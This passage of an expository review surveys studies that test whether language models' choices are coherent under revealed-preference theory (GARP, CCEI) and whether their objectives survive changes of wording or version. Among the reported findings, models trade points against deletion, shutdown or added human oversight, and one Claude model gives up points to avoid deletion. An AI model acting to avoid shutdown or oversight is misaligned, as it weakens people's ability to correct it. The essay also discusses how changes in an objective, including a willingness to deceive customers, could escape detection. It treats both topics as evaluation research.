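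The figures are hard to believe. Wen reports 99 GARP violations in 100 runs for the basic role, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnologist. If these count failed runs, then 12 of the biotechnologist's runs passed and had a CCEI of 1. Those 12 runs alone contribute 0.12 to the average CCEI, so the other 88 must have averaged less than 0.01. In a typical failing run, the model would then have repeatedly turned down bundles costing less than a hundredth of what it spent.

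Wen's row for GPT-3.5 has a similar problem. It lists 3 violations and a mean CCEI of 0.873, and Wen attributes both to Chen and colleagues. But if only 3 runs in 100 failed, the mean could not be below 0.97, and Chen and colleagues reported means of at least 0.997.

Wang and colleagues also assigned roles, including occupations with descriptions of their tasks, and found no significant effect on the CCEI of any of their four models. They did not test o1-mini, so they haven't shown that Wen is wrong about that model. But their figures are consistent with one another, and there is currently little reason to think that an expert role makes a model's choices incoherent.

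Roles did change what the models chose in a separate set of games about sharing money and taking risks. Occupations made a significant difference in 48% of the comparisons, and traits such as age and gender in 26%. So a role may change a model's preferences without changing how consistent they are, and the CCEI alone would not show the change.

### Putting a price on a moral opinion

Money and food come in quantities that an experimenter can price, but moral opinions don't. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gets round this with a survey in which agreeing with a statement uses up a budget. He presented 39 models with five statements and asked them to rate each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that it is morally acceptable to:

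- withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings;
- let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient;
- use personal data without consent for the benefit of society;
- accept some risk of harm to a few people to save many;
- restrict people's autonomy for the good of society.

Each model first answered freely, then answered 160 more times with a limit on the combinations of ratings it could give. In one of these rounds, every rating starts at 0, and the model has 12 points to use. Raising the rating of the first statement by 1 uses 2 points, and raising any other rating by 1 uses 1 point. The answers (0, 3, 3, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) both use all 12 points, so from either answer, a model can raise its rating of the first statement only by lowering another rating.

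This works only if the model's free answer would take more than its budget. A model whose free answer is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) would use only 6 units when the ratings start at 0, and would have no use for the rest. Seror therefore varies the starting point. In some rounds every rating starts at 5 and spending lowers it, and in others some ratings start at 0 and some at 5. If a model's free answer takes 12 units or less from one starting point, he uses the opposite one. Moving all five ratings across the whole scale takes 30 units, so the free answer then takes at least 18, which is always more than the budget.

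Seror combined each of the 32 possible starting points with five sets of prices to make the 160 rounds. The rules allow 521 combinations of ratings in each round. To keep the prompts short, he showed the model a random 100 of them and asked for the number of its preferred combination.

Most of the combinations were missing from the lists, so even a model with perfectly stable opinions could violate GARP because its favourite might not have been available. Seror therefore adapted a test by Cherchye and colleagues whose null hypothesis is random choice. For each model, he simulated 1,000 choosers who picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the simulated choosers had a CCEI at least as high as its own.

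Random choice was a realistic alternative to choosing by one utility function. Several models answered "Option 1" round after round, which amounts to choosing at random because the options were in random order. One Mistral model added that it had chosen at random because it had no personal preferences.

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5% level, and two of those, Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, also passed at the 1% level. If every model had chosen at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level. So at least some of the seven probably answered systematically, but we can't be confident that all of them did. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, among the smallest models available. When it answered freely, it gave 0 to all five statements, but the utility function that best fits its other answers peaks near the middle of the scale.

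Passing also meant much less than it did in the tests with points. None of the seven models satisfied GARP exactly, and the lowest CCEI among them was 0.333. At that level, a choice counts as preferred to a rejected combination only if the rejected one cost 4 or less out of a budget of 12. Seror points out that the short lists lower these scores, which therefore understate the models' consistency.

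The estimated ideal ratings of all seven models were between 2.2 and 3.1, close to the neutral 2.5. The models may have moderate opinions, but a model that ignored the statements and preferred the most middling numbers on the list would also produce consistent choices with a peak near 2.5. Seror acknowledges that the method can't show where the consistency comes from, and that the models may be imitating moral talk in their training text.

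Seror also ran a pooled test across the seven models. In each of 500 repetitions, he drew 20 answers from each model and sorted the models into groups whose combined answers were consistent at a CCEI of 0.333. A typical pair of models landed in the same group about 30% of the time, and the most similar pair did so 48% of the time. Seror interprets this as a shared core of moral reasoning, but that seems premature without knowing how often models that chose at random would be grouped together.

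### Which models have taken the test?

Nobody appears to have published a GARP test on budgets for a model released in 2026. The newest models with a score seem to be the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Researchers have studied newer models in other ways. For example, *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compared how models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 choose gambles with how they price them.

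*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests choices from menus instead of budgets. The model had to answer with a single label, and the researchers used the scores it computed for the labels just before answering to measure the options' utility. They checked six conditions, including transitivity and whether the comparison between two options stayed the same when a third was added to the menu. The models were coherent about the economic content of the options, but features that should make no economic difference also affected their choices.

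Newer models would probably also score close to 1 on the original 25 tasks, since GPT-4o already did. A test with more goods would be more informative, because Chen, Wang and Wen all used two goods and so could not have found a cycle like the earlier one with three goods, in which no two choices conflict.

### Consistency as a training signal

Andrews makes the same point about goods and budgets, and argues that it is easy to fix because a language model will answer thousands of questions cheaply. He proposes to use revealed-preference tests for training as well as evaluation. The procedure has three steps:

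1. Generate budgets automatically, for groceries in one batch, say, and retirement savings in another.
2. Give the model a role that stays fixed within the batch, and record what it chooses.
3. Compute 1 − CCEI, and either report it as a measure of inconsistency or penalise the model for it during training.

Unlike most language model training, the method needs no human ratings or correct answers. A common training approach is to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the usual version assumes each answer has a single underlying score. This makes the reward model's rankings consistent by design, but doesn't guarantee that the language model trained on them will choose consistently. Some newer methods drop the assumption, and according to the survey, no study has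 yet tested whether the models they produce satisfy GARP.

Andrews also proposes a stricter test for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a chooser can buy claims that pay out if it rains and claims that pay out if it stays dry. With 10 to spend and both claims costing 1, the chooser buys 6 rain claims and 4 dry claims. Later, with 24 to spend, rain claims still cost 1 but dry claims cost 2, and the chooser buys 6 rain claims and 9 dry claims. These choices pass GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 15 on the first occasion. But the first purchase suggests the chooser thinks rain is at least as likely as dry weather. In the second, the chooser bought more dry claims even though they cost more, which suggests the chooser thinks dry weather is more likely.

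A fixed belief about the weather and a fixed, concave utility function for money cannot together explain both purchases. The chooser may have seen a new forecast, in which case only the belief changed. GARP alone would not have detected any change. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this stricter test to a language model.

He warns that "coherence is not enough", because a model can pass all these tests with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. In the social tasks, for example, a model that always kept everything and one that always gave everything away would both have a CCEI of 1, even though their objectives are opposite.

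Using the penalty in training raises the same problem. A model could reduce it to zero by always spending half its budget on each good, whatever the goods were. Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other kinds of training, which would have to teach the model that some goods are worth more than others.

### Predicting people

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, instead use GARP to help a model predict what human consumers will buy. They started with Amazon's Chronos-2, which forecasts series of numbers. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, trained the model further on 40,000 of them and used the other 10,000 to check the training. To create each shopper, they drew random purchases one at a time and kept each one only if adding it to those already kept didn't violate GARP.

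They then tested the model on 154 people who had each made 50 choices among three goods in an earlier experiment. Although only 20 of them satisfied GARP, the extra training reduced the error in predicting a person's next choice by 31% and the error over the next 5 to 15 choices by 17–18%. These figures compare the model with the version that had no extra training, so part of the gain may come from learning how budgets and prices work in general. Training another copy on random choices from the same budgets would show how much of the gain comes from consistency.

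Aguiar and Kashaev prefer this approach to Andrews's penalty. They argue that a penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that the CCEI depends heavily on the design of the experiment.

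## Does the same utility survive a change of wording, task or model version?

GARP tests of language models have usually covered one kind of question at a time. A model that passes could still have a different utility function when somebody rewords the question, gives the model a task to carry out or trains it further. Andrews's method wouldn't reveal this, because a model could have a CCEI of 1 in every context while having a different utility function in each.

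Some researchers have therefore asked models about the same preferences in different formats. Others have checked whether a model's preferences affect how well it works, or have compared different versions of a model.

### Fitting utilities to pairwise choices

Most of these studies don't use budgets. The researchers ask a model to choose between two options, repeat the question with many other pairs, and find the utilities that best predict the answers. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability of choosing option *i* over option *j* as

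exp(*u*ᵢ) / (exp(*u*ᵢ) + exp(*u*ⱼ)).

If tea has a utility of 1 and coffee a utility of 0, the chooser should pick tea 73% of the time. The method doesn't require prices, so it can cover things that nobody could put in a budget, such as saving lives in different countries.

No utility function can account for all the choices in a record that fails GARP, but a fitting procedure always produces some utilities. Suppose a chooser picks tea over coffee 70% of the time, coffee over water 70% of the time, and water over tea 70% of the time. The best fit gives all three drinks the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, which is no better than chance. Researchers therefore leave some answers out of the fit and check how many of them the fitted utilities predict.

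High accuracy doesn't rule out cycles. Suppose a chooser ranks 20 drinks consistently, except that three drinks in the middle form a cycle. The best ranking correctly predicts the choice in 189 of the 190 possible pairs, an accuracy of 99.5%, but a test for cycles would reject the same choices.

In another respect, the formula demands more than GARP, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out. If someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time and coffee over water 73% of the time, the formula requires them to choose tea over water 88% of the time. Someone who chose tea over water only 75% of the time would still have a consistent ranking but wouldn't fit the formula.

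### Two ways to ask what a flight is worth

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one utility function, measured in dollars, could explain a model's answers to two kinds of question. Each prompt briefly described a user, such as someone who wants a low fare and will accept a less convenient flight, and the model had to judge what that user would pay.

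- An item question asks for the most this person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and gives no price.
- An offer question describes two items with their prices, and asks how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent. A negative answer means that the second item would have to be cheaper.

Ford and colleagues assume that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price. Suppose flight A is worth 400 to the user and costs 300, while flight B is worth 350 and costs 200. A's utility is then 100 and B's is 150, so the answer to the offer question should be the difference, 50.

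This allows two checks. The item check compares the answer to an offer question with the figure implied by two item questions, which here is (350 − 200) − (400 − 300) = 50. The path check compares A and B through a third offer, C. If C is better than A by 20 and B is better than C by 30, then a direct comparison should again show that B is better than A by 50.

The researchers asked 300 questions, 240 about offers and 60 about items. The questions covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three user descriptions for each, which made nine groups. Each model answered every question 15 times without seeing its earlier answers, and the researchers averaged the results. For each group, they looked for the dollar values that best fitted all the averages, allowing each item to have any value. They rejected the hypothesis of one utility function if the remaining errors were larger than random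 variation between answers would explain.

All six models failed this test overall. Five failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 failed in four. The first three columns of the table give the typical error remaining after the best fit, as a percentage of the average listed price. A reversal is an item check in which the two methods clearly favour opposite offers.

| | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Failed path checks | Failed item checks | Reversals |
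|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

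Qwen 3.6 failed least often, but it was probably not the most consistent model, since its errors for flights and hotels were the largest of the six. A test like this rejects less often when a model's answers vary more between calls, which may explain Qwen's low failure rate. The large errors for hotels are also partly due to the design. With only three kinds of room, the fit had three values to adjust for 23 questions, compared with 19 values for 38 questions about flights.

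Reversals were much rarer than failures. Depending on which kind of question it asked, a shopping program would have picked a different offer in 6 of 48 comparisons with Claude Opus 4.8 and in one with GPT-5.5. So the models usually kept the order of the two offers, even when their answers implied different gaps between them. GARP is only about order, so a chooser with a stable ranking could satisfy it and still fail Ford and colleagues' test. For instance, another 50 dollars may matter more to somebody who has just paid 1,000 for a room than to somebody who has paid 100. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves out such effects, but the effects should be small for flights costing a few hundred dollars, and most of the models failed there too.

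The failures also concern guesses about what a stranger would pay. A person with very stable tastes might still guess inconsistently if they knew only that the stranger wanted to "keep the fare low". The results are a good reason not to treat such guesses as measurements of a user's utility function, but they are much weaker evidence about what the model itself would choose. Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to people, whose stated willingness to pay also depends on how they are asked.

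In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues broke four comparisons into more and more steps, such as by changing an apartment's size a little at a time. GPT-OSS's path and direct answers differed by 8.3% of the average price with two steps and by 36.2% with 16. Every model had a larger gap with 16 steps than with two. Small errors in the same direction would produce this pattern. For example, overstating each step by 2 dollars adds up to 32 dollars over 16 steps.

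Changing the question format can also reverse a model's ranking of two options. In *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, models tended to choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Models may focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Or a model may switch between several ways of answering, each coherent on its own, whose combined answers could be inconsistent. Or it may have learned the pattern from descriptions of the same reversal in people. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

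MINT Research kept one option fixed and improved the other step by step. When GLM-4.5 chose between saving an alligator and a level of human happiness that rose at each step, it chose happiness less often after two of the steps. Real falls would be incoherent, but these could be due to chance because there were only 20 trials at each level. A model with a true 50% chance of choosing happiness at two neighbouring levels would show a fall of at least 10 percentage points about one time in three.

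### Rewording a choice between portfolios

Chen and colleagues had already lowered GPT-3.5's consistency scores by restating prices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* looks at whether rewording also changes what a model prefers. Each question offers two investment portfolios with a stated average return, *r*, and a stated standard deviation, *s*, which measures how much the return varies. The study fits the utility function

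*r* − β(*r*² + *s*²),

where a higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. All twelve models in the study were risk-averse, with values of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114. For seven of them, the study repeated the questions in two other wordings. One used a compact table, and the other replaced phrases such as "choose" and "options" with neutral synonyms.

| | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral synonyms |
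|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 25. A chooser with this utility function takes the safer one if β is above 0.0068. By these estimates, the smaller Llama model and Ministral 3 would choose the safer portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under the other two, while Gemma 4 would choose the riskier one under all three. For the smaller Llama model, the wording made a bigger difference than the choice among all twelve models.

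Within each wording, the models' rankings were mostly transitive, so a consistency test run on one wording at a time would miss the change.

The order of the options also mattered, mostly when the two portfolios were about equally good. The study swapped the two portfolios in each pair and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened 14% of the time when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% of the time when the fitted utilities were equal. The 42% doesn't count against a stable utility function if the models were indifferent between those portfolios.

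When the study asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the effect of position became stronger in all four and changed direction in one. The estimates of β rose in two models and fell in the other two.

Gambee (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences?*, asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they would rather do, using twelve tasks that included writing a poem, designing a deadly virus and doing nothing. In one format the models could write freely, and in the other they had to pick an option. Gambee fitted Bradley–Terry utilities and set the utility of doing nothing to 0. Every other task's utility had the same sign for both models and in both formats, but its size often differed.

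Refusal training could explain some of the agreement about signs. Five of the twelve tasks were requests for serious harm, such as the virus, and any model trained to refuse such requests would put them below doing nothing. The differences in size may partly reflect how randomly each model chose, because this kind of utility model gives a more random chooser utilities closer to 0, even if the order of the options stays the same. Some of the difference also came from refusals, since both models often declined to choose between two harmful tasks when they could write freely. In one refusal, Haiku described the options as a test of whether it would cooperate rather than real work.

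### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A model could give the same answer in every format and still not act on it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models did better work when doing so would lead to an outcome they preferred.

Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's pairwise choices, using a method from an earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues. Some choices were between policies, and others were about saving lives, with options that differed in the religion, nationality or species of those saved. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The lowest figure for any model and type of outcome was 88.9%. By this measure, all seven models had coherent rankings.

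The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the model's entry won. For one entry, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

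Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the judges could detect a difference in effort. The table shows how often the first kind of entry won, excluding ties.

| First entry | Second entry | First entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
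| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from a preferred outcome, but 25 showed one from urging the model to do well.

The models' work improved when the prompt urged them to do better, so they can't have produced equally good work for both outcomes because they were always doing their best. They could also have thought both outcomes were worth working for, as someone who would rather save lives in one country than another may work just as hard for either. That doesn't seem to be the explanation, because Zhou and Ackerman report that preferred outcomes didn't lead to better work than no outcome at all.

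The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, which is harder to rule out. In that case, they had no reason to try harder, whatever they preferred. Their work did get worse when the promised outcome was harmful, but that doesn't show they believed in the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a habit of resisting harmful requests would make the work worse either way. So the experiment is good evidence that these rankings don't motivate models in this kind of task, but it doesn't show that the rankings are unstable.

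Other behaviour does match what models say they prefer. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of five models, reports that all five had highly consistent preferences across two independent ways of asking. According to Zhou and Ackerman, these preferences matched the models' advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. This makes sense if a ranking carries over best to questions that resemble the original one. Recommending a charity resembles choosing between two charities much more than translating a paragraph well does.

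### From one model to the next

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models on the same game, including older and newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. In each round, the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Its goal is to get as many points as possible. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also has an unwelcome consequence, such as deletion, shutdown or more human oversight, at a level from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. Each model played 50 times at every level.

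Model generations differed considerably, but not in a consistent direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices did not respond significantly to the level in any version of the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's responded in all six. GPT-4o's choices also responded in all six, but the newer GPT-5's did so clearly in only three. Claude Opus 4.1 responded only to deletion, and gave up points to avoid it at every level above 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the 3 points until the level reached 5.

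Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 each made consistent choices about deletion, but they would fail a test that pooled their choices. Opus 4.1 chose a safe number over 3 points with a level 1 threat of deletion, while Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 points with a level 4 threat over the same safe number. One utility function could explain both choices only if a level 4 threat were no worse than a level 1 threat. Opus and Sonnet are different models, so the contradiction isn't surprising, but the same comparison would work for two versions of one model.

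Mikaelson and colleagues classify only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and game (10.4%) as showing coherent preferences, and 26 as showing no trade-off. These figures make the models look less consistent than a revealed-preference test would. A model that always picks 3 counts as showing no trade-off, but its choices fit a utility function that depends only on points, which is what the instructions asked for. Tiny fluctuations can also get a model classified as unstable, as would happen if it picked 3 in 90% of rounds at level 3, in 92% at level 4 and never from level 5 onwards.

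### A change made on purpose

The clearest case of a changed utility function is one that researchers produced deliberately. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes fine-tuning the smaller Llama model, or training it further on a chosen set of examples. Before this training, the model's β was 0.0091. The researchers trained one copy towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another towards 0.0045. On new questions, their estimated βs were 0.00009 and 0.0046.

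Both copies were still consistent. The first ranked every set of three portfolios without a cycle, and the second did so about 96% of the time. A consistency test would show the change only if it pooled choices from different versions of the model. Of the two portfolios described earlier, the original model would take the safer one, and the copy nearly indifferent to risk would take the riskier one. The study estimated β for each version separately and did not pool their choices.

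But rewording the questions as a compact table had already lowered the original model's β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, almost as large a change as the training produced. If researchers tested the original model in one wording and a later version in another, a test that pooled the choices could reject a single utility function even if the training had changed nothing. They would have to give both versions the same questions in several wordings and check whether choices conflict more between versions than between wordings within one version.

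None of these studies ran such a test on successive versions of a model, or followed a model through a long conversation or as it built up a memory of earlier work. Ford and colleagues, Mikaelson and colleagues, and the portfolio study all asked each question in a fresh session. This keeps one answer from influencing the next, but it can't show whether a model's preferences drift over hours of continuous use.

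## What does a pass or a failure show about a change of objective?

Separate and pooled tests work the same way for two versions of a language model as for two periods of a shopper's choices. The test results can combine in four ways.

| Separate tests | Pooled test | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | Passes | One unchanging utility function could explain every choice, but the objective may still have changed. |
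| Both pass | Fails | Each period has a utility function that fits, but no single one fits both. A change of objective would produce this result, and so would several other things. |
| At least one fails | Fails | A single change between the periods can't be the whole explanation. The chooser was inconsistent within a period, or the change came at a different date. |
| At least one fails | Passes | Impossible, because the pooled test includes every comparison in the separate tests. |

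For the same reason, the pooled CCEI can never be higher than the lower of the two separate ones. The last combination can occur only if passing is defined differently. In the test by Cherchye and colleagues, a chooser passes by being more consistent than chance, which requires at least four purchases. Two periods with three purchases each would each fail, but the six purchases together could pass.

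Even when the choices within one period fail the test, the sizes of the violations can help show whether the objective changed. Suppose the two periods have CCEIs of 0.95 and 0.93. If the pooled CCEI is also 0.93, the choices conflict no more seriously across the periods than within them. If it is 0.70, the worst contradictions must involve choices from both periods, and a change of objective might explain them.

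### How a pass can hide a change

Suppose a chooser has 10 to spend in each period. She spends a share *a* of it on tea at prices (1, 2), and later a share *b* at prices (2, 1). At the other period's prices, the first bundle would have cost 5 + 15*a* and the second 20 − 15*b*. GARP therefore fails only if *a* is at most 1/3 and *b* is at least 2/3, with at least one of these strict. (If *a* is exactly 1/3 and *b* exactly 2/3, she buys the same bundle twice.)

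| Share spent on tea | Bundles bought | Cost at the other period's prices | GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 0.8 | (2, 4), (4, 2) | 8, 8 | Fails |
| 0.5, then 0.6 | (5, 2.5), (3, 4) | 12.5, 11 | Passes |
| 0.8, then 0.2 | (8, 1), (1, 8) | 17, 17 | Passes |

Suppose that in each period she prefers to spend a fixed share of her budget on tea, whatever the prices. Then her taste has changed in all three rows, and by as much in the last row as in the first, but the test detects only the change in the first row.

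A better test of the same purchases wouldn't help, because a complete reversal of taste and no change at all can leave the same record. Someone who always maximises the quantity of tea to the power 2/3 plus the quantity of coffee to the power 2/3 would buy exactly (8, 1) and then (1, 8). She buys much more of whichever drink is cheaper because she readily substitutes one for the other. Many utility functions fit any record that passes, so finding one that fits both periods doesn't show that the chooser had it in both.

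Offering someone the same budget repeatedly cannot reveal a change of objective through a GARP violation, because any number of choices from one identical budget satisfy GARP, however different they are. Suppose tea costs 1 a packet and coffee costs 2. A chooser spends 10 on ten packets of tea one month and 10 on five packets of coffee the next. Each bundle cost exactly what she spent on the other, so neither was strictly cheaper and her choices do not violate GARP. Under GARP, we would conclude that she is indifferent between the two bundles.

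SARP rejects these choices, but it would also reject the choices of somebody who is indifferent and tosses a coin. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a single switch is weak evidence of any change. If a model bought only tea in 90 of 100 runs before an update and in 10 of 100 afterwards, we could be confident that its behaviour had changed, even though GARP would find no contradiction. We still couldn't tell whether it now preferred coffee or had always been indifferent and now broke ties differently.

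A fixed rule can also hide a change of objective. Suppose an office manager always spends half his budget on tea and half on coffee, a rule that passes revealed-preference tests at any prices. He does this at first to please the staff and later to impress visiting clients. Because he follows the same rule throughout, no test based on his purchases could detect the change.

A record of choices also contains no direct evidence about options the chooser was never offered. Andrews's point that there is no further test of rationality to run once a record passes applies only to the choices already collected. A model's choices between tea and coffee could pass in every version while its willingness to deceive a customer changed completely. To detect that change, an experimenter would have to offer choices that include deceiving the customer.

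### Failures without a change of objective

Random variation alone can make two consistent periods conflict when pooled. Suppose a chooser faces two sets of prices and her tastes never change, but the share of her budget she spends on tea is equally likely to be anything from 20% to 80% each time. If she makes one purchase at each set of prices, her choices violate GARP about 5% of the time. With ten purchases at each, they violate it 84% of the time. If we divide those twenty purchases into an early and a late half, with five at each set of prices in each half, there is about an 8% chance that both halves pass but the pooled test fails.

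Wording is another possible cause. A change of wording lowered one small language model's estimated dislike of risk almost as much as deliberate retraining did. Andrews would count contradictions between different wordings of the same problem as violations and penalise the model for them. This makes sense in training, since users will phrase the same question in many ways and should get compatible answers. But it would confound a test of whether an update changed the model's objective.

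The record may also leave out something that affects the value of the recorded goods. *Revealed Price Preference* describes a utility function over a limited set of goods as a reduced form that implicitly holds fixed everything else that matters, such as the consumer's wealth and the prices of other goods. If one of these changes, purchases can conflict even though the consumer's full utility function has not changed.

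For example, suppose someone always maximises the quantity of tea she drinks multiplied by the quantity of coffee. Her office gives her six packets of tea in period 1 and six packets of coffee in period 2. With 10 to spend at prices (1, 2) in period 1, she buys (2, 4), so she has eight packets of tea and four of coffee. At prices (2, 1) in period 2, she spends another 10 on (4, 2), so she has four of tea and eight of coffee. Each choice is the best she can make, but her purchases are the record that fails GARP. Six packets left over from the previous month would have the same effect as six free ones.

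A researcher who didn't know about the free drinks could wrongly attribute these purchases to a change in the taste for tea, since such changes can explain almost any record.

### Changed beliefs

People's purchases can change because their beliefs change while their goals stay the same, as with smokers who learned about heart disease. The philosopher Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), he argues that preferences determine choices only together with beliefs. If he is right, we can infer a preference from a choice only when we know what the chooser believed.

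A change in the buyer's beliefs can produce the failing tea and coffee record even if her objective stays the same. Suppose she always wants as many fresh packets as possible and doesn't care which drink they contain. In period 1 she believes half the tea is stale, and in period 2 she believes half the coffee is stale. At period 1's prices, she expects a fresh packet to cost 2 whichever drink she buys, so (2, 4) is as good as anything else she can afford. The same is true of (4, 2) at period 2's prices.

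Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that arguments like Hausman's establish much less than he thinks. She argues that economists must refer to beliefs when describing options, but can still interpret preferences in terms of behaviour. We could then say that the buyer chose between coffee and half-stale tea in period 1, and between tea and half-stale coffee in period 2. These are different options, so the buyer's choices no longer conflict. Beck (2024) argues in *The specter of revealed preference theory* that the recent philosophical defences of the theory all fail, including the strategies for rehabilitating it.

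Who is right about the meaning of "preference" matters little for a test of changed objectives, because both views require evidence about what the chooser believed. Hausman's argument requires it, and we also need it to decide which options were the same in both periods. If we redescribe the options whenever beliefs might have changed, no two periods have any options in common, and no record of choices can fail the test.

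Evidence about beliefs can sometimes make strange choices informative. *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences* describes someone who sees six heads in a row and then chooses to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, the same person makes the opposite choice. If they believe that a run is due to end, they are attaching blueberries to the outcome they think more likely, so they prefer blueberries. If we suppose instead that they enjoy betting on changes in coin tosses, we learn nothing about which berries they like.

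### Can behaviour separate a goal from the way someone pursues it?

Beliefs are only one of the things that connect a goal to an action. People also differ in how far ahead they plan and which mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, group all of this together as a planner. The planner turns a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and π the policy, then

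*p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't help. Even so, the observer can't recover *p* and *R* separately. Suppose that Ana drinks tea whenever she can. Here are three explanations:

- She likes tea, and does whatever gets her the most of what she likes.
- She dislikes tea, and always does whatever gets her the least of what she likes.
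- She doesn't care what happens, and drinks tea anyway.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. So whatever someone does on Ana's behalf, her behaviour can't rule out a reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject the second and third explanations by preferring simpler theories, even though both seem far-fetched. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second explanation reverses the sign of the first one's reward function and makes the planner minimise instead of maximise, which adds very little to the program. The third needs little more than a description of what Ana does. A realistic account of a person, by contrast, has to specify their biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong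 and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that inferring someone's preferences requires normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't learn these from behaviour alone. Revealed-preference tests make one such assumption, that people choose the best option they can afford. Someone who reliably acted against their own goals could also pass GARP, and we would then infer the reverse of their real preferences.

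Critics have replied that a realistic account of a person can be complicated and still be the simplest one that produces all of their behaviour, because people's goals and ways of thinking are part of what causes that behaviour. The critics add that a similar argument would apply to physics. We could "explain" the history of the universe with laws that just list everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is no help in finding the real laws.

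This seems a fair objection to the claim that realistic explanations of people are needlessly complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. But it doesn't affect their point about reversing signs, because the reversed version of the simplest explanation is almost as simple. We could rule out the reversed version by assuming that people usually act in ways that promote their goals, but that assumption is normative, even if very plausible.

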